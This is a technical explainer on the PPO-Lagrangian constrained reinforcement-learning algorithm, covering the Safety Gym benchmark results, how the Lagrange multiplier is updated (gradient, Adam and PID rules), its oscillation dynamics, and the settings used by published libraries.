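# PPO-Lagrangian in Safety Gym and Safe RLHF

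## How PPO-Lagrangian trains an agent under a cost limit

PPO-Lagrangian is a reinforcement-learning algorithm for tasks with a safety requirement. It trains an agent to earn as much reward as possible while keeping a second quantity, the cost, under a limit that a person chooses. During training, the algorithm raises the weight on the cost, called the Lagrange multiplier, while the agent exceeds the limit and lowers it while the agent stays below the limit. PPO stands for proximal policy optimization, a widely used training method. TRPO-Lagrangian adds the same adjustable weight to an older method, trust region policy optimization. Both became standard baselines after OpenAI researchers tested them in 2019 on Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks. A group at Peking University later applied the approach to language models.

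### Reward, cost and the limit

A reinforcement-learning agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Its policy is the rule that turns states into actions, usually a neural network that assigns a probability to each possible action. Policy-gradient methods improve the policy by trial and error. After the agent has acted for a while, the algorithm estimates each action's advantage, which is how much more or less reward the action brought than the policy's average in that state. It then adjusts the network's parameters slightly to make actions with a positive advantage more likely and the rest less likely.

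Nothing in this procedure separates doing the task well from doing it safely. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the work that introduced Safety Gym, proposed to keep the two apart with an older formalism, the constrained Markov decision process or CMDP. A Markov decision process is the usual mathematical description of a reinforcement-learning task. The constrained version adds one or more cost functions, each with its own limit. Write J_R for the expected total reward of a policy π, J_C for its expected total cost per episode, and d for the cost limit. The problem is then

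maximize J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d,

and a policy that meets the condition is feasible.

In their experiments, the robot incurred a cost of 1 at every step in which it did something unsafe, such as entering a marked hazard. An episode lasted 1,000 steps and the limit d was 25, so a feasible policy could act unsafely in 2.5 percent of steps. The limit applies only to the average, so a policy that incurs no cost in nine episodes and a cost of 250 in the tenth is still feasible. Ray and colleagues mention stricter conditions that CMDPs allow, such as a cap on the probability of a high-cost episode or a separate limit in every state, but PPO-Lagrangian in its usual form enforces neither.

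### Why set a limit instead of a penalty

A cost limit is in the same units as the safety requirement. Someone who will accept 25 unsafe steps per episode sets the limit to 25 and can count afterwards whether the agent complied. The alternative is to subtract a fixed penalty of w points per unit of cost from the reward and run ordinary PPO. Ray and colleagues object that nobody can check beforehand which w yields the level of safety they want. If w is too small, the agent will be unsafe, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing.

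Weights & Biases' *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning* shows how hard it is to choose a fixed penalty weight. It tests a range of weights in SafeLife, a set of game-like tasks that score an agent's side effects. On a harder task, no weight gave both good reward and few side effects, and every agent scored worse than one that took no action. On an easier task, in which the agent removes patterns, overall scores were high, the trade-off between performance and safety was much more abrupt, and the exact weight hardly mattered so long as it was small. A weight tuned on one task is therefore a poor guide to the right weight for another. A cost limit would have spared the designer the search over weights, but it would not have fixed the bad trade-off on the harder task.

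Ray and colleagues also argue that a fixed weight doesn't account for safety while the agent is still learning, and that constraints solve this problem. That claim is too strong for PPO-Lagrangian, because its weight typically starts near zero and grows only once the agent has exceeded the limit. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) reports that the intermediate policies often violate the constraint. A more persuasive argument for constraints is that safety requirements tend to saturate, meaning that past some point, lower cost brings no useful gain. A limit marks that point, whereas a fixed penalty keeps penalizing cost below it.

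Someone still has to write the cost function, and a badly written one produces an agent that satisfies the constraint but is unsafe. Ray and colleagues accept that constraints do not remove this problem. They note that methods for learning rewards from human judgments can also learn costs, and they conjecture that prohibitions transfer between tasks more easily than goals do. For example, a cost for hitting a person is relevant whatever a robot is building.

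### The objective and the price of cost

Gradient methods cannot handle the constrained problem directly, so the algorithm moves the limit into the objective, with a weight λ that may not be negative:

max over π, min over λ ≥ 0, of J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)

This is the same problem because taking the minimum over λ for each policy rules out those that exceed the limit. If a policy is under the limit, J_C − d is negative and any positive λ would increase the total, so the minimum is at λ = 0, where only J_R remains. If a policy is over the limit, increasing λ lowers the total without bound. The maximum over policies is therefore reached by the feasible policy with the most reward.

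In practice nobody solves the inner minimum for every policy. The algorithm alternates between a policy step, which improves the policy at the current λ, and a multiplier step, which moves λ. For the policy's parameters the gradient is that of J_R minus λ times that of J_C. For λ the gradient is −(J_C − d), and a step downhill gives

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − d)),

where η is the multiplier learning rate. OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, a tutorial from an open-source library of safe reinforcement-learning algorithms, leaves d out of the objective. That is harmless for the policy step, because λd does not depend on the policy. It would ruin the multiplier step, since λ would then rise for as long as any cost remained, and the tutorial's update formula does include d.

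The multiplier λ sets how much reward justifies one more unit of cost. At λ = 0.5, an action that adds 2 units of expected cost must bring more than 1 unit of reward to be worth taking. λ rises while the agent is over its limit and falls once it is under, which makes riskier actions worthwhile again. The updates can settle with J_C equal to d and λ positive, or with λ at zero because the best unconstrained policy already respects the limit. So when the constraint matters, a well-trained agent ends up at the limit, not comfortably below it, and getting a safety margin requires setting d below the cost that is actually acceptable.

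Stooke and colleagues point out that multiplying every reward by a constant leaves the best policy unchanged but multiplies the correct λ by that constant, and that the starting value of λ and its learning rate must change in proportion. Comparing λ values from different environments is therefore meaningless unless the rewards and costs share a scale.

### One training iteration

Each iteration starts by running the current policy for a fixed number of steps to collect data. Ray and colleagues used 30,000 steps (30 full episodes) for the two simpler robots and 60,000 steps (60 full episodes) for a four-legged one. They trained the simpler robots for ten million steps in total, or about 333 iterations.

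Next, the algorithm estimates J_C by averaging the total cost per episode. This average may include episodes from earlier iterations. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, trained driving agents with OmniSafe and describe its training cost as a mean over the last 100 completed episodes. Each of their iterations, which many libraries call epochs, had 20,000 steps, and each episode had at most 1,000. When episodes run to full length, the last 100 span five iterations, so λ depends partly on costs from policies that training has already replaced.

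Then λ moves. The OmniSafe source code updates the multiplier before it touches the policy, as does the training loop of Stooke and colleagues, so the policy step already uses the new price. (OmniSafe's tutorial describes the opposite order in its explanation of the theory. The code is what runs.)

The algorithm next estimates which actions were responsible for the reward and the cost. Two networks, called critics, predict how much reward and how much cost will follow from each state. The algorithm compares these predictions with what followed to compute a reward advantage A_R and a cost advantage A_C for each recorded action. Some earlier implementations trained a single critic on reward and weighted cost together. Stooke and colleagues keep them separate so that the predictions stay valid when λ changes. λ may change quickly, and each change would make a combined critic's predictions out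 of date.

Two details of this step can mislead someone reading a configuration file. The settings named "lam" and "lam_c" in *Lagrangian Methods*, a documentation page for the open-source library SafePO, control how the advantage estimates trade noise against bias, not the Lagrange multiplier. The same page lists a discount factor of 0.99 per step, so the policy step gives a cost 100 steps ahead a little over a third of the weight of an immediate one. The episode cost used to update λ is not discounted, so it counts early and late costs equally.

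With both advantages in hand, the algorithm combines them:

A = (A_R − λA_C) / (1 + λ)

The numerator is the reward advantage A_R minus λ times the cost advantage A_C. Without the denominator, a large λ would inflate the gradient and could move the policy far from where it was, which Stooke and colleagues found destabilizing. They define u = λ/(1 + λ), so the combination becomes (1 − u)A_R − uA_C, a weighted average of A_R and −A_C. Reward and cost count equally at λ = 1, and their weights are one tenth and nine tenths at λ = 9. Dividing by 1 + λ never changes the sign of the combined advantage or which policy is best for a given λ, but it makes the influence of reward shrink as λ grows.

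PPO then takes its usual step, using the combined advantage in place of the reward advantage. For each recorded action, it divides the action's new probability by its old one and multiplies this ratio by the advantage. Once the ratio has moved outside a narrow band in the direction the advantage favors, clipping removes any further gain. With SafePO's setting of 0.2, the band runs from 0.8 to 1.2. PPO limits the change this way because the data came from the old policy and are a poor guide to a very different one. Tetteh and Fleming also stopped the step early when the new policy had drifted too far from the old one. Stooke and colleagues clip the reward and cost objectives separately, whereas OmniSafe combines the advantages before clipping.

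Last, the algorithm refits both critics to the new data, and the next iteration begins.

TRPO-Lagrangian differs only in the policy step. Instead of clipping, TRPO bounds the KL divergence (a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another) between the old and new policies and looks for the best step within that bound. OmniSafe's *The Lagrange Algorithms* gives the same combined advantage for both methods. Dividing by 1 + λ has almost no effect in TRPO, because the bound already fixes the length of the step and scaling the objective doesn't change the step's direction.

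### A multiplier step by hand

SafePO's documentation illustrates the multiplier step with a limit of 25, a measured cost of 50, a starting λ of 0.001 and a learning rate of 0.035. By the formula above, the new λ is 0.001 + 0.035 × 25 = 0.876.

SafePO gets a different number because it updates λ with Adam, an optimizer that divides each gradient by a running estimate of the gradient's typical size. On the first step, that estimate is based only on the current gradient, so the quotient is 1 or −1 and λ moves by the learning rate, to about 0.036.

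For an action with a reward advantage of 1 and a cost advantage of 2, the choice of optimizer alone determines whether training discourages the action. After the plain gradient step, the combined advantage is (1 − 1.752)/1.876, or about −0.40, so PPO makes the action less likely. After the Adam step, it is (1 − 0.072)/1.036, or about +0.90, so PPO makes the action more likely. If the old policy chose the action 30 percent of the time, clipping at 0.2 removes the incentive to lower that probability below about 24 percent in the first case or raise it above about 36 percent in the second.

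This action breaks even when the multiplier is 0.5. If the cost stayed at 50, Adam would raise the multiplier by 0.035 per epoch and pass 0.5 on the fifteenth, so the first fourteen policy steps would all favor the action. Adam would need 25 epochs to reach the value that the plain step reached in one.

Tetteh and Fleming saw the same behavior in their training logs. Two of their driving runs exceeded the limit in the first epoch by 45.45 and 150.40, and in both λ rose from 0.001 to 0.036. Plain gradient steps would have raised it to about 1.6 and 5.3. Later Adam steps also depend on past gradients, but at a learning rate of 0.035, λ always moved by less than 0.046 per epoch. Their method adds an image-based term to the multiplier step, but removing that term in a replay of the updates changed λ by at most 0.00036. At that pace, a run of 50 epochs cannot raise λ much past 2.3, however large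 the violations. If the task needs a larger λ, the run will end with the agent still over its limit.

The plain step is not necessarily better. A learning rate of 0.035 is too large for it at this scale of cost, because it moves λ from almost nothing to 0.876 on the evidence of a few dozen noisy episodes. Stooke and colleagues use plain steps and treat 0.001 as a moderate rate, which would move λ by 0.025 for an excess of 25, not far from Adam's 0.035. In the plain step, η is the change in λ per unit of excess cost, whereas in Adam it is roughly the change per epoch. Copying the number from one kind of code into the other therefore makes the step in this example 25 times too large or too small.

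### Settings in published implementations

OmniSafe updates λ with an optimizer step that reduces −λ(J_C − d), then resets λ to zero if the step made it negative. By default, λ has no upper bound, but the user can set one. The configuration sets the optimizer, which was Adam in Tetteh and Fleming's runs. A comment in the code gives the plain gradient formula, so a reader who relies on it will predict the wrong λ. Stooke and colleagues also cut λ off at zero, but Safe RLHF, the language-model version, updates the logarithm of λ and so needs no cutoff.

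FSRL, a third library, has different defaults. It updates λ with a PID rule, a method from control engineering that damps oscillations in cost. Its cost limit is infinite, so training is unconstrained unless the user sets a finite one.

| Source | Multiplier step | Starting λ | Learning rate | Cost limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ray and colleagues | Gradient descent | Not reported | Not reported | 25 |
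| SafePO, documentation example | Adam | 0.001 | 0.035 | 25 |
| OmniSafe, main runs of Tetteh and Fleming | Adam | 0.001 or 0 | 0.035 | 25 |
| FSRL, defaults | PID | Not applicable | Three gains: 0.05, 0.0005, 0.1 | Infinite |

The gaps in the first row matter to anyone comparing a new result with the 2019 baselines, because two PPO-Lagrangian programs with the same limit of 25 can raise λ at very different speeds. OmniSafe's tutorial warns that the method is sensitive to these settings: a high starting λ or learning rate tends to reduce reward, and a low one tends to allow violations.

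Normalization is another source of difference. Tetteh and Fleming standardized both sets of advantages before combining them, so their λ no longer weighs cost against reward in the original units. A published λ can be interpreted only together with that setting. The curve of λ over training is informative with or without normalization, and OmniSafe logs it by default. If λ is still climbing and the cost is still above d when the run stops, the run was too short or the multiplier too slow, and the final reward comes from an agent whose violations were not yet fully penalized.

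## What the Safety Gym benchmark measured and found

The baselines come from Safety Gym, which OpenAI released on November 21, 2019. Until then, researchers had tested constrained methods in different environments with different evaluation procedures, so results were hard to compare across papers. Ray and colleagues provided common tasks, an evaluation protocol and a first set of scores. Those scores contradicted an earlier result that had favored constrained policy optimization (CPO), a rival method.

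### The robots and what they must avoid

In every environment, a robot moves across a cluttered floor. The simplest robot, Point, has one actuator for turning and one for driving. Car has two separately driven wheels that it must coordinate even to go straight. Doggo has four legs and twelve joint controls, so it must first learn to walk. Each robot can be given one of three tasks: reach a series of goal positions (Goal), press a series of highlighted buttons (Button), or push a box to a series of positions (Push).

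Each of the nine combinations comes at three levels. Level 0 contains nothing unsafe and is meant for debugging. Level 1 has some unsafe elements and level 2 has many more, and together these two levels provide 18 environments with constraints. Hazards are circles on the floor that do not obstruct the robot, so an agent that ignores the cost signal can drive through them. Vases move when the robot touches them, pillars are fixed in place, and "gremlins" move on their own. In the Button tasks, pressing the wrong button is also unsafe.

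Every unsafe step adds a cost of 1 regardless of severity, so a step inside a hazard counts the same as a collision with a gremlin. The layout changes at random at the start of every episode, so the robot cannot memorize a safe route and has to react to its sensors.

### Protocol and metrics

Ray and colleagues set the limit at 25 per 1,000-step episode in every environment and used three random seeds for each. They trained Doggo for 100 million steps, ten times as long as Point and Car. They tuned the settings by hand for each class of algorithm and cautioned that the results do not show the best each class can do.

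They reported three metrics:

- Return is the average total reward per episode at the end of training.
- Violation is the amount by which the final expected cost exceeds the limit, or zero if it does not.
- Cost rate is all the cost incurred during training divided by all the steps taken. A rate of 0.025 corresponds to an average of exactly 25 per episode over the whole run.

Cost rate is there because trial and error can do damage long before the final policy exists, which matters if the robot is real.

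Because rewards and costs differ in scale between environments, the authors divided each metric by the result of unconstrained PPO in the same environment. For violation, this gives

normalized violation = max(0, J_C − d) / (J_C of PPO − d).

For example, if PPO's cost is 125, a normalized violation of 0.026 means a cost of 27.6. Runs below the limit count as zero and cannot offset runs above it, so an algorithm whose cost fluctuates around the limit will get a small positive average. The normalized cost rate is harder to interpret. A value of 0.245 means the average cost is within the limit if PPO's rate is 0.1, but above it if PPO's rate is 0.15.

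"Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning" ranks every agent that meets the cost limit above every agent that exceeds it. Between two agents that meet the limit, one is better if it has a higher return without a higher cost rate, or a lower cost rate without a lower return. The paper notes that a run whose cost swings wildly can have the same cost rate as a steady one. A very long run can also have a low cost rate despite a dangerous start.

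### The scores

The first three columns of figures are averages over all 18 environments, and the last three break down return by robot.

| Algorithm | Return | Violation | Cost rate | Return, Point | Return, Car | Return, Doggo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 | 0.348 | 0.373 | 0.0 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 | 1.436 | 1.158 | 0.688 |
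| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 | 0.565 | 0.374 | 0.054 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 | 1.005 | 0.794 | 0.552 |

Both Lagrangian methods removed about 98 percent of PPO's excess cost but also lost most of its return. TRPO-Lagrangian had a higher return than PPO-Lagrangian but a slightly higher cost rate, so neither is better overall by the benchmark's rule. Part of the difference in return comes from the underlying optimizer, because plain TRPO also had a higher return than plain PPO.

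PPO-Lagrangian's average return of 0.24 includes a complete failure on Doggo, where its return was 0.0. Unconstrained PPO learned to walk and reach goals with the same robot. PPO-Lagrangian's normalized violation on Doggo was only 0.021, close to the limit, but an agent can satisfy a cost limit without accomplishing anything. Judged by violations alone, these runs would have counted as successes. Returns also fell with difficulty, from 0.354 on level 1 to 0.126 on level 2 for PPO-Lagrangian and from 0.509 to 0.153 for TRPO-Lagrangian.

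### CPO and the reversal of the 2017 result

CPO was the method that should have won. Like TRPO, it limits how far the policy may move in one update, but it makes the cost limit a condition of the update itself. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, defined the step from a policy π_k as

maximize E[A_R] subject to J_C(π_k) + E[A_C]/(1 − γ) ≤ d and KL divergence ≤ δ,

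where the expectations are over the new policy's actions, γ is the discount factor and δ bounds the size of the step. The algorithm approximates reward and cost as linear in the change of parameters, then solves this simpler problem for the penalty weight. It shortens the resulting step until estimates from the data satisfy both conditions. If no permitted step can reach the limit, it takes one that only reduces cost. CPO thus computes its weight from scratch at every update, whereas PPO-Lagrangian carries λ over and adjusts it.

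The 2017 paper also proved that one exact update can overshoot the limit by at most √(2δ)·γε/(1 − γ)², where ε is the largest expected cost advantage, in absolute value, that the new policy has in any state. This bound is loose. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, it is about 1,400ε, while the total discounted cost cannot exceed 100 if each step costs at most 1. The bound is therefore informative only if ε is below about 0.07.

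In Achiam and colleagues' experiments, CPO kept costs close to the limit. Agents had to run in a circle without leaving a safe zone or gather apples while avoiding bombs. The comparison baseline was a primal-dual method, essentially TRPO-Lagrangian, that used the same kind of policy step as CPO and updated its multiplier, λ, with a constant learning rate. The baseline usually ended up meeting the cost limit but often over- or under-corrected during training. With a four-legged robot, its cost spiked around iteration 350, when the robot learned to run, because λ could not rise fast enough. Starting λ at 1,000 prevented violations in the simplest environments but could substantially reduce return.

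On Safety Gym, CPO exceeded the cost limit in nearly every environment, and its excess cost was more than half of PPO's. OpenAI's release post, *Safety Gym* (2019), called Lagrangian methods "surprisingly better than CPO". Joshua Achiam was the lead author of the CPO paper and a co-author of the benchmark, so bias against CPO is unlikely to explain the result. In his thesis, *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Achiam wrote that the benchmark exposed CPO's limitations and led him in a different direction, toward the PID update.

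Ray and colleagues blamed approximation errors and inferred that the new environments were harder. Such errors could plausibly hurt CPO more. *CSPO* (2026), which proposes a newer constrained method, describes λ in primal-dual training as accumulating violations over iterations. CPO does not accumulate violations, so a systematic error in its cost prediction can recur at every update.

The comparison was not exact, because the 2017 version of CPO included a safety margin that Ray and colleagues left out. This margin was a learned estimate of the probability of soon entering an unsafe state, and it counted as extra cost. But the 2017 paper also tested CPO without the margin and found that it nearly met the constraints, so the omission is probably not the main reason the results differed. *Constrained Proximal Policy Optimization* (2023) found that CPO exceeded the limit in all four of its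 tasks and gave the same explanation as Ray and colleagues.

### The same baselines in later benchmarks

Ji, Zhou and colleagues (2023) note in *OmniSafe* that OpenAI's code had received no updates since its release and depended on a deprecated version of TensorFlow. Their library reimplements the algorithms. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a successor to the environments, built by many of the same researchers. It adds new robots and tasks, including a group in which a robot must run forward without exceeding a speed limit. The developers also adjusted the Point and Car robots to reduce shaking, so scores for these robots are not directly comparable with those from 2019.

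OmniSafe's *On-Policy Algorithms*, a page of benchmark results, gives raw returns and costs after 10 million steps with a cost limit of 25. Each cell below shows return first, then cost.

| Task | PPO | PPO-Lagrangian | TRPO-Lagrangian | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 25.4 / 55.7 | 13.0 / 25.8 | 18.5 / 23.0 | 20.5 / 28.8 |
| CarGoal1 | 33.4 / 58.1 | 13.3 / 21.7 | 27.0 / 26.8 | 25.5 / 43.3 |
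| PointGoal2 | 25.5 / 159.3 | 2.0 / 41.2 | 4.6 / 26.0 | 2.5 / 40.8 |
| CarGoal2 | 29.9 / 194.2 | 1.6 / 13.8 | 3.7 / 40.0 | 3.6 / 32.7 |

Applying the 2019 formula to OmniSafe's averages for all eight Goal and Button tasks gives normalized violations of about 0.05 for PPO-Lagrangian, 0.03 for TRPO-Lagrangian and 0.16 for CPO. The order is the same as in 2019, but CPO is much closer to the others. TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO earned about the same return, 0.28 and 0.27 of PPO's, while PPO-Lagrangian earned 0.16 of it. PPO-Lagrangian's cost also varied widely, with a standard deviation larger than the mean on all eight tasks.

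The Safety-Gymnasium paper, which uses the SafePO library, ranks the algorithms differently on compliance. On its 20 level 1 navigation tasks, PPO-Lagrangian met the limit in 14, while TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO each met it in 8. TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO again had higher returns, averaging 0.64 and 0.67 of PPO's return, compared with 0.36 for PPO-Lagrangian. TRPO-Lagrangian therefore had a higher return than PPO-Lagrangian in all three sets of results, but it did not have better compliance in all three.

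Differences in the code probably explain much of this disagreement. Ji and colleagues ran OpenAI's original code and their own, SafePO, on the same tasks. On PointGoal1, OpenAI's PPO-Lagrangian achieved 0.66 of PPO's return at 0.77 times the cost limit, while SafePO's version achieved 0.47 at 1.5 times the limit. On the four navigation tasks in this comparison, CPO's cost was 2.0 to 3.7 times the limit with OpenAI's code and 1.1 to 1.8 times with SafePO. CPO's poor results in 2019 may therefore be partly due to OpenAI's implementation, although CPO exceeded the limit in both.

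*GUARD* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2023) tested eight algorithms on a wider range of robots. All eight were built on TRPO, so the benchmark includes TRPO-Lagrangian but not PPO-Lagrangian. On four representative test suites, Lagrangian methods as a group had the lowest costs, while CPO and its variant PCPO earned more reward but were less safe, especially with complex robots. This matches the 2019 Safety Gym results. However, GUARD sets the cost limit to zero, so the multiplier λ can never fall, and the results provide little evidence of how well it settles when the limit is positive.

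### What to check when a paper beats PPO-Lagrangian

PPO-Lagrangian is still a standard comparison in 2026. *CSPO* calls the primal-dual scheme behind it the canonical first-order approach. *CAPSULE* (2026), which tests a method for perturbing unsafe actions, lists both Lagrangian methods among its established baselines. Tetteh and Fleming built their method on PPO-Lagrangian.

PPO-Lagrangian's reported performance varies widely. *SteinGate* (2026), which proposes a method for rare high-cost outcomes, reports that PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian stayed above the cost limit. In *CRAX* (2026), a new benchmark, PPO-Lagrangian was the only baseline to meet every cost limit on the two harder levels. Both results may be right, since the tasks differ, but a baseline that never gets under its limit may also have a Lagrange multiplier that rises too slowly.

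Tuning is therefore the first thing to check. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that comparing a heavily tuned algorithm with one on default settings measures tuning effort as much as algorithm quality. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) runs its baseline with "standard PPO-Lagrangian" hyperparameters, but no single standard exists. A report is more useful if it includes the library, the starting λ, the multiplier learning rate and the number of settings tried for each method. On PointGoal1, a new method with 0.6 times PPO's return at 0.95 times the limit would beat SafePO's PPO-Lagrangian but lose to OpenAI's.

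A win can also be uninformative because of the tasks chosen. Ji and colleagues found that on the speed-limit tasks, safe algorithms kept their average cost within the cost limit and differed little in reward, whereas results varied far more on navigation tasks. *CAPSULE* uses only the speed-limit tasks.

Detecting small differences between methods takes many seeds. Tetteh and Fleming compared PPO-Lagrangian with their own method in another simulator, using three seeds at each of two training lengths. Average cost was slightly lower with their method (34.7 versus 36.1), but it did better in only four of the six matched pairs, and they concluded that there was no detectable improvement. Among other recent papers, *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026) uses six seeds and *CRAX* uses ten.

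Results at a single cost limit are also weak evidence that a method can follow whatever limit a user sets. Safety Gym's environments do not prescribe a limit, and Ray and colleagues chose 25 for their experiments. *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* still uses only 25 for PPO-Lagrangian. *SGPC* (2026), which mainly compares its method with Lagrangian versions of algorithms that reuse old data, provides a better test by also using limits of 15 and 5.

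Final scores also leave out the harm done during training. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) notes that many benchmarks compare only the final policy's return and cost, although Ray and colleagues had proposed cost rate to measure safety throughout training. Two methods can both finish at a cost of 25 after 10 million steps, even if one took 500,000 unsafe steps along the way (a cost rate of 0.05) and the other took 250,000 (a rate of 0.025).

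## Why the multiplier becomes unstable and what helps

Some of the unsafe behavior during training comes from the multiplier itself. Under the usual update, cost often swings above and below the limit instead of settling there. Stooke and colleagues saw such swings, or an overshoot that settled slowly, in most Safety Gym environments. In one of their runs with the four-legged Doggo robot, cost and λ oscillated throughout training, a quarter of a cycle apart. In such a cycle, λ peaks when cost has already fallen back to the limit and reaches its lowest point when cost has climbed back to it.

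### Why λ lags behind cost

The multiplier step adds η times the current excess to λ, so λ is in effect a running total of past violations. It keeps rising while cost is above the limit, even if cost is falling quickly. λ is therefore highest when cost reaches the limit, and the heavy penalty pushes cost well below it. λ then falls until cost returns to the limit from below, when the penalty is lightest and cost overshoots again. In control engineering, a rule that responds only to accumulated error is called integral control. A quarter-cycle lag, here of λ behind cost, is typical when such a rule is poorly tuned.

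A toy model reproduces the cycle. Let x be cost minus the limit, and let y be λ minus its ideal value, the one that would hold cost steady. Each iteration consists of a multiplier step and then a policy step:

y ← y + ηx

x ← x − ay

Here a is the amount by which one extra unit of λ lowers cost in one policy step. Suppose a = 1 and η = 0.04, with cost starting 20 above the limit and λ at its ideal value. At the eighth update, cost drops just below the limit and λ peaks at 4 above its ideal value. At the fifteenth, cost is 20 below the limit. The cycle takes about 31 updates and repeats forever without shrinking.

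Adding 0.2x to the penalty, so that the policy step subtracts a(y + 0.2x), shrinks the swing by about 11 percent per update. Cost then falls only about 6 below the limit, and after 31 updates about 3 percent of the original swing remains. The added term helps because it depends on the current excess, so it is zero when cost reaches the limit and reduces the penalty when cost is below it.

In this model, a cycle takes roughly 2π/√(aη) updates. If cost starts at the limit but λ is off by y₀, cost swings by about y₀√(a/η). Quadrupling η therefore halves both the length of the cycle and the size of the swing.

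The model ignores noise and the floor at λ = 0. It also keeps a and the ideal λ constant, whereas both can change as the agent learns. Stooke and colleagues started from a more general equation that Platt and Barr had analyzed in 1988. Written for the policy parameters θ, with f as the loss to minimize, g as the excess cost and α as the multiplier's learning rate, it is:

θ̈ + Aθ̇ + αg∇g = 0, where A = ∇²f + λ∇²g

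This is the equation of a spring with friction. The friction comes from the matrix A, which depends on the curvature of the loss and the cost. The system settles if A is positive definite. The toy model has no friction. Stooke and colleagues showed that a penalty term proportional to the current excess, with strength β, adds β∇g∇gᵀ to A, which can increase the friction but never reduce it.

### The PID update

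Stooke and colleagues therefore replaced the usual multiplier step with a PID update, named for its proportional, integral and derivative terms. After each measurement of J_C, it computes:

Δ = J_C − d

I ← max(0, I + Δ)

D = max(0, J_C − previous J_C)

λ = max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D D)

The gains K_P, K_I and K_D are set by hand. With K_P and K_D at zero, the update is the ordinary one and K_I is the multiplier learning rate η. The proportional term K_P Δ has the same effect as the 0.2x above. The derivative term raises λ when cost is rising, even if cost is still under the limit, and is zero when cost is falling. The integral term is still needed because the other two are zero once cost settles at the limit, and keeping cost there usually requires a positive λ.

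Cost estimates are noisy, and a rule that reacts to the latest estimate passes the noise on to λ. So Stooke and colleagues smoothed the proportional and derivative inputs with moving averages and measured the rise in cost over 15 iterations instead of one. Using their gains without the smoothing will make λ fluctuate more.

On DoggoButton1, a proportional term with K_P = 1 damped the oscillations at all four cost limits tested, from 50 to 200. In a sweep of K_I over several orders of magnitude on DoggoGoal2, with K_P at 0.25 or 1, most oscillations became indistinguishable from noise once K_I was above 0.0001, and returns stayed fairly high as long as K_I was below 0.1. Proportional control also reduced the total excess cost incurred during training in all four environments where it was measured, for K_I below 0.1, so K_I needed less precise tuning. The derivative term removed the remaining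 overshoot on DoggoButton1. When the limit rose from 10 to 35 partway through training on PointGoal1, the derivative term made cost climb toward the new limit more gradually.

Raising η alone also stops the swings in cost, as the toy model suggests, but it lowers return. On DoggoButton1, ordinary updates with η = 0.1 controlled cost well, but λ kept jumping between nearly zero and values so large that the agent could learn almost nothing from reward in those iterations. With η = 0.001 and a proportional term, λ stayed fairly steady and the agent could learn from reward in every iteration. A flat cost curve therefore doesn't prove that the multiplier is working well, so λ is also worth plotting, without smoothing.

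### Sensitivity to the scale of rewards

The correct λ grows in proportion to the rewards, so multiplying all rewards by 10 has the same effect on the multiplier as dividing its gains by 10. The effective gains can also change within a single run, because the size of the rewards relative to the costs may change considerably as the agent improves.

Stooke and colleagues' remedy is to rescale the cost gradient by the ratio of the gradients' lengths:

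β = ‖∇J_R‖ / ‖∇J_C‖

The policy step then follows (1 − u)∇J_R − uβ∇J_C, where u = λ/(1 + λ) as before. At λ = 1, the reward and cost terms are equal in size whatever their units. At a constrained optimum the two terms cancel, so ∇J_R = λ∇J_C in the original units. The ratio β already accounts for that λ, so the correct λ in the rescaled step should be near 1. When the rewards on PointGoal1 were multiplied by 0.1, 1 and 10, the three learning curves differed dramatically without the ratio and were nearly identical with it.

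### What convergence theory assumes

*An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the main theoretical results, which give some reason to expect that the right λ exists and that training can find it. Paternain and colleagues proved in 2019 that constrained reinforcement learning has zero duality gap. This means that if you take the best penalized score for each λ, the lowest of these scores equals the highest reward achievable within the limit. Borkar showed in 2005 that the alternating updates converge if λ moves on a slower timescale than the policy and the critics.

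For its own method, *PPO-EAL* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) requires both step sizes to shrink over time and the ratio of the multiplier's step size to the policy's to go to zero. A constant η, as in the gradient-rule settings of the earlier sections, does not meet this condition.

Even a run that met the condition could violate the cost limit for a long time. If λ changes much more slowly than the policy, the policy has time to adapt fully to a penalty that is still too small. The proofs describe where training ends up but don't bound the cost during training.

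The right λ doesn't guarantee a feasible policy either. Suppose an agent can follow a risky policy with reward 10 and cost 50, a safe one with reward 0 and cost 0, or any random mixture of them, and the cost limit is 25. The best feasible choice is to follow each half the time, for a reward of 5. The right λ is 0.2, but at that value every mixture has the same penalized score, including those over the limit. Just below 0.2 the risky policy scores highest, and just above it the safe one does, so an algorithm that fully optimized the policy at each λ would jump between costs of 50 and 0. PPO's small policy steps make these jumps less abrupt but don't remove their cause.

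### How the update rules compare in the Leiden study

Spoor and colleagues at Leiden University tested how much the choice of update rule matters. Their study, first released in October 2025 and revised in March 2026, covers 2,480 PPO runs on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks in the revised version, with 10 seeds per setting and 35 million steps per run. For each task, they trained agents at 25 fixed values of λ between 0.1 and 10 and estimated which value would just meet the cost limit. They then compared that fixed λ with the gradient rule and a PID rule at two cost limits per task.

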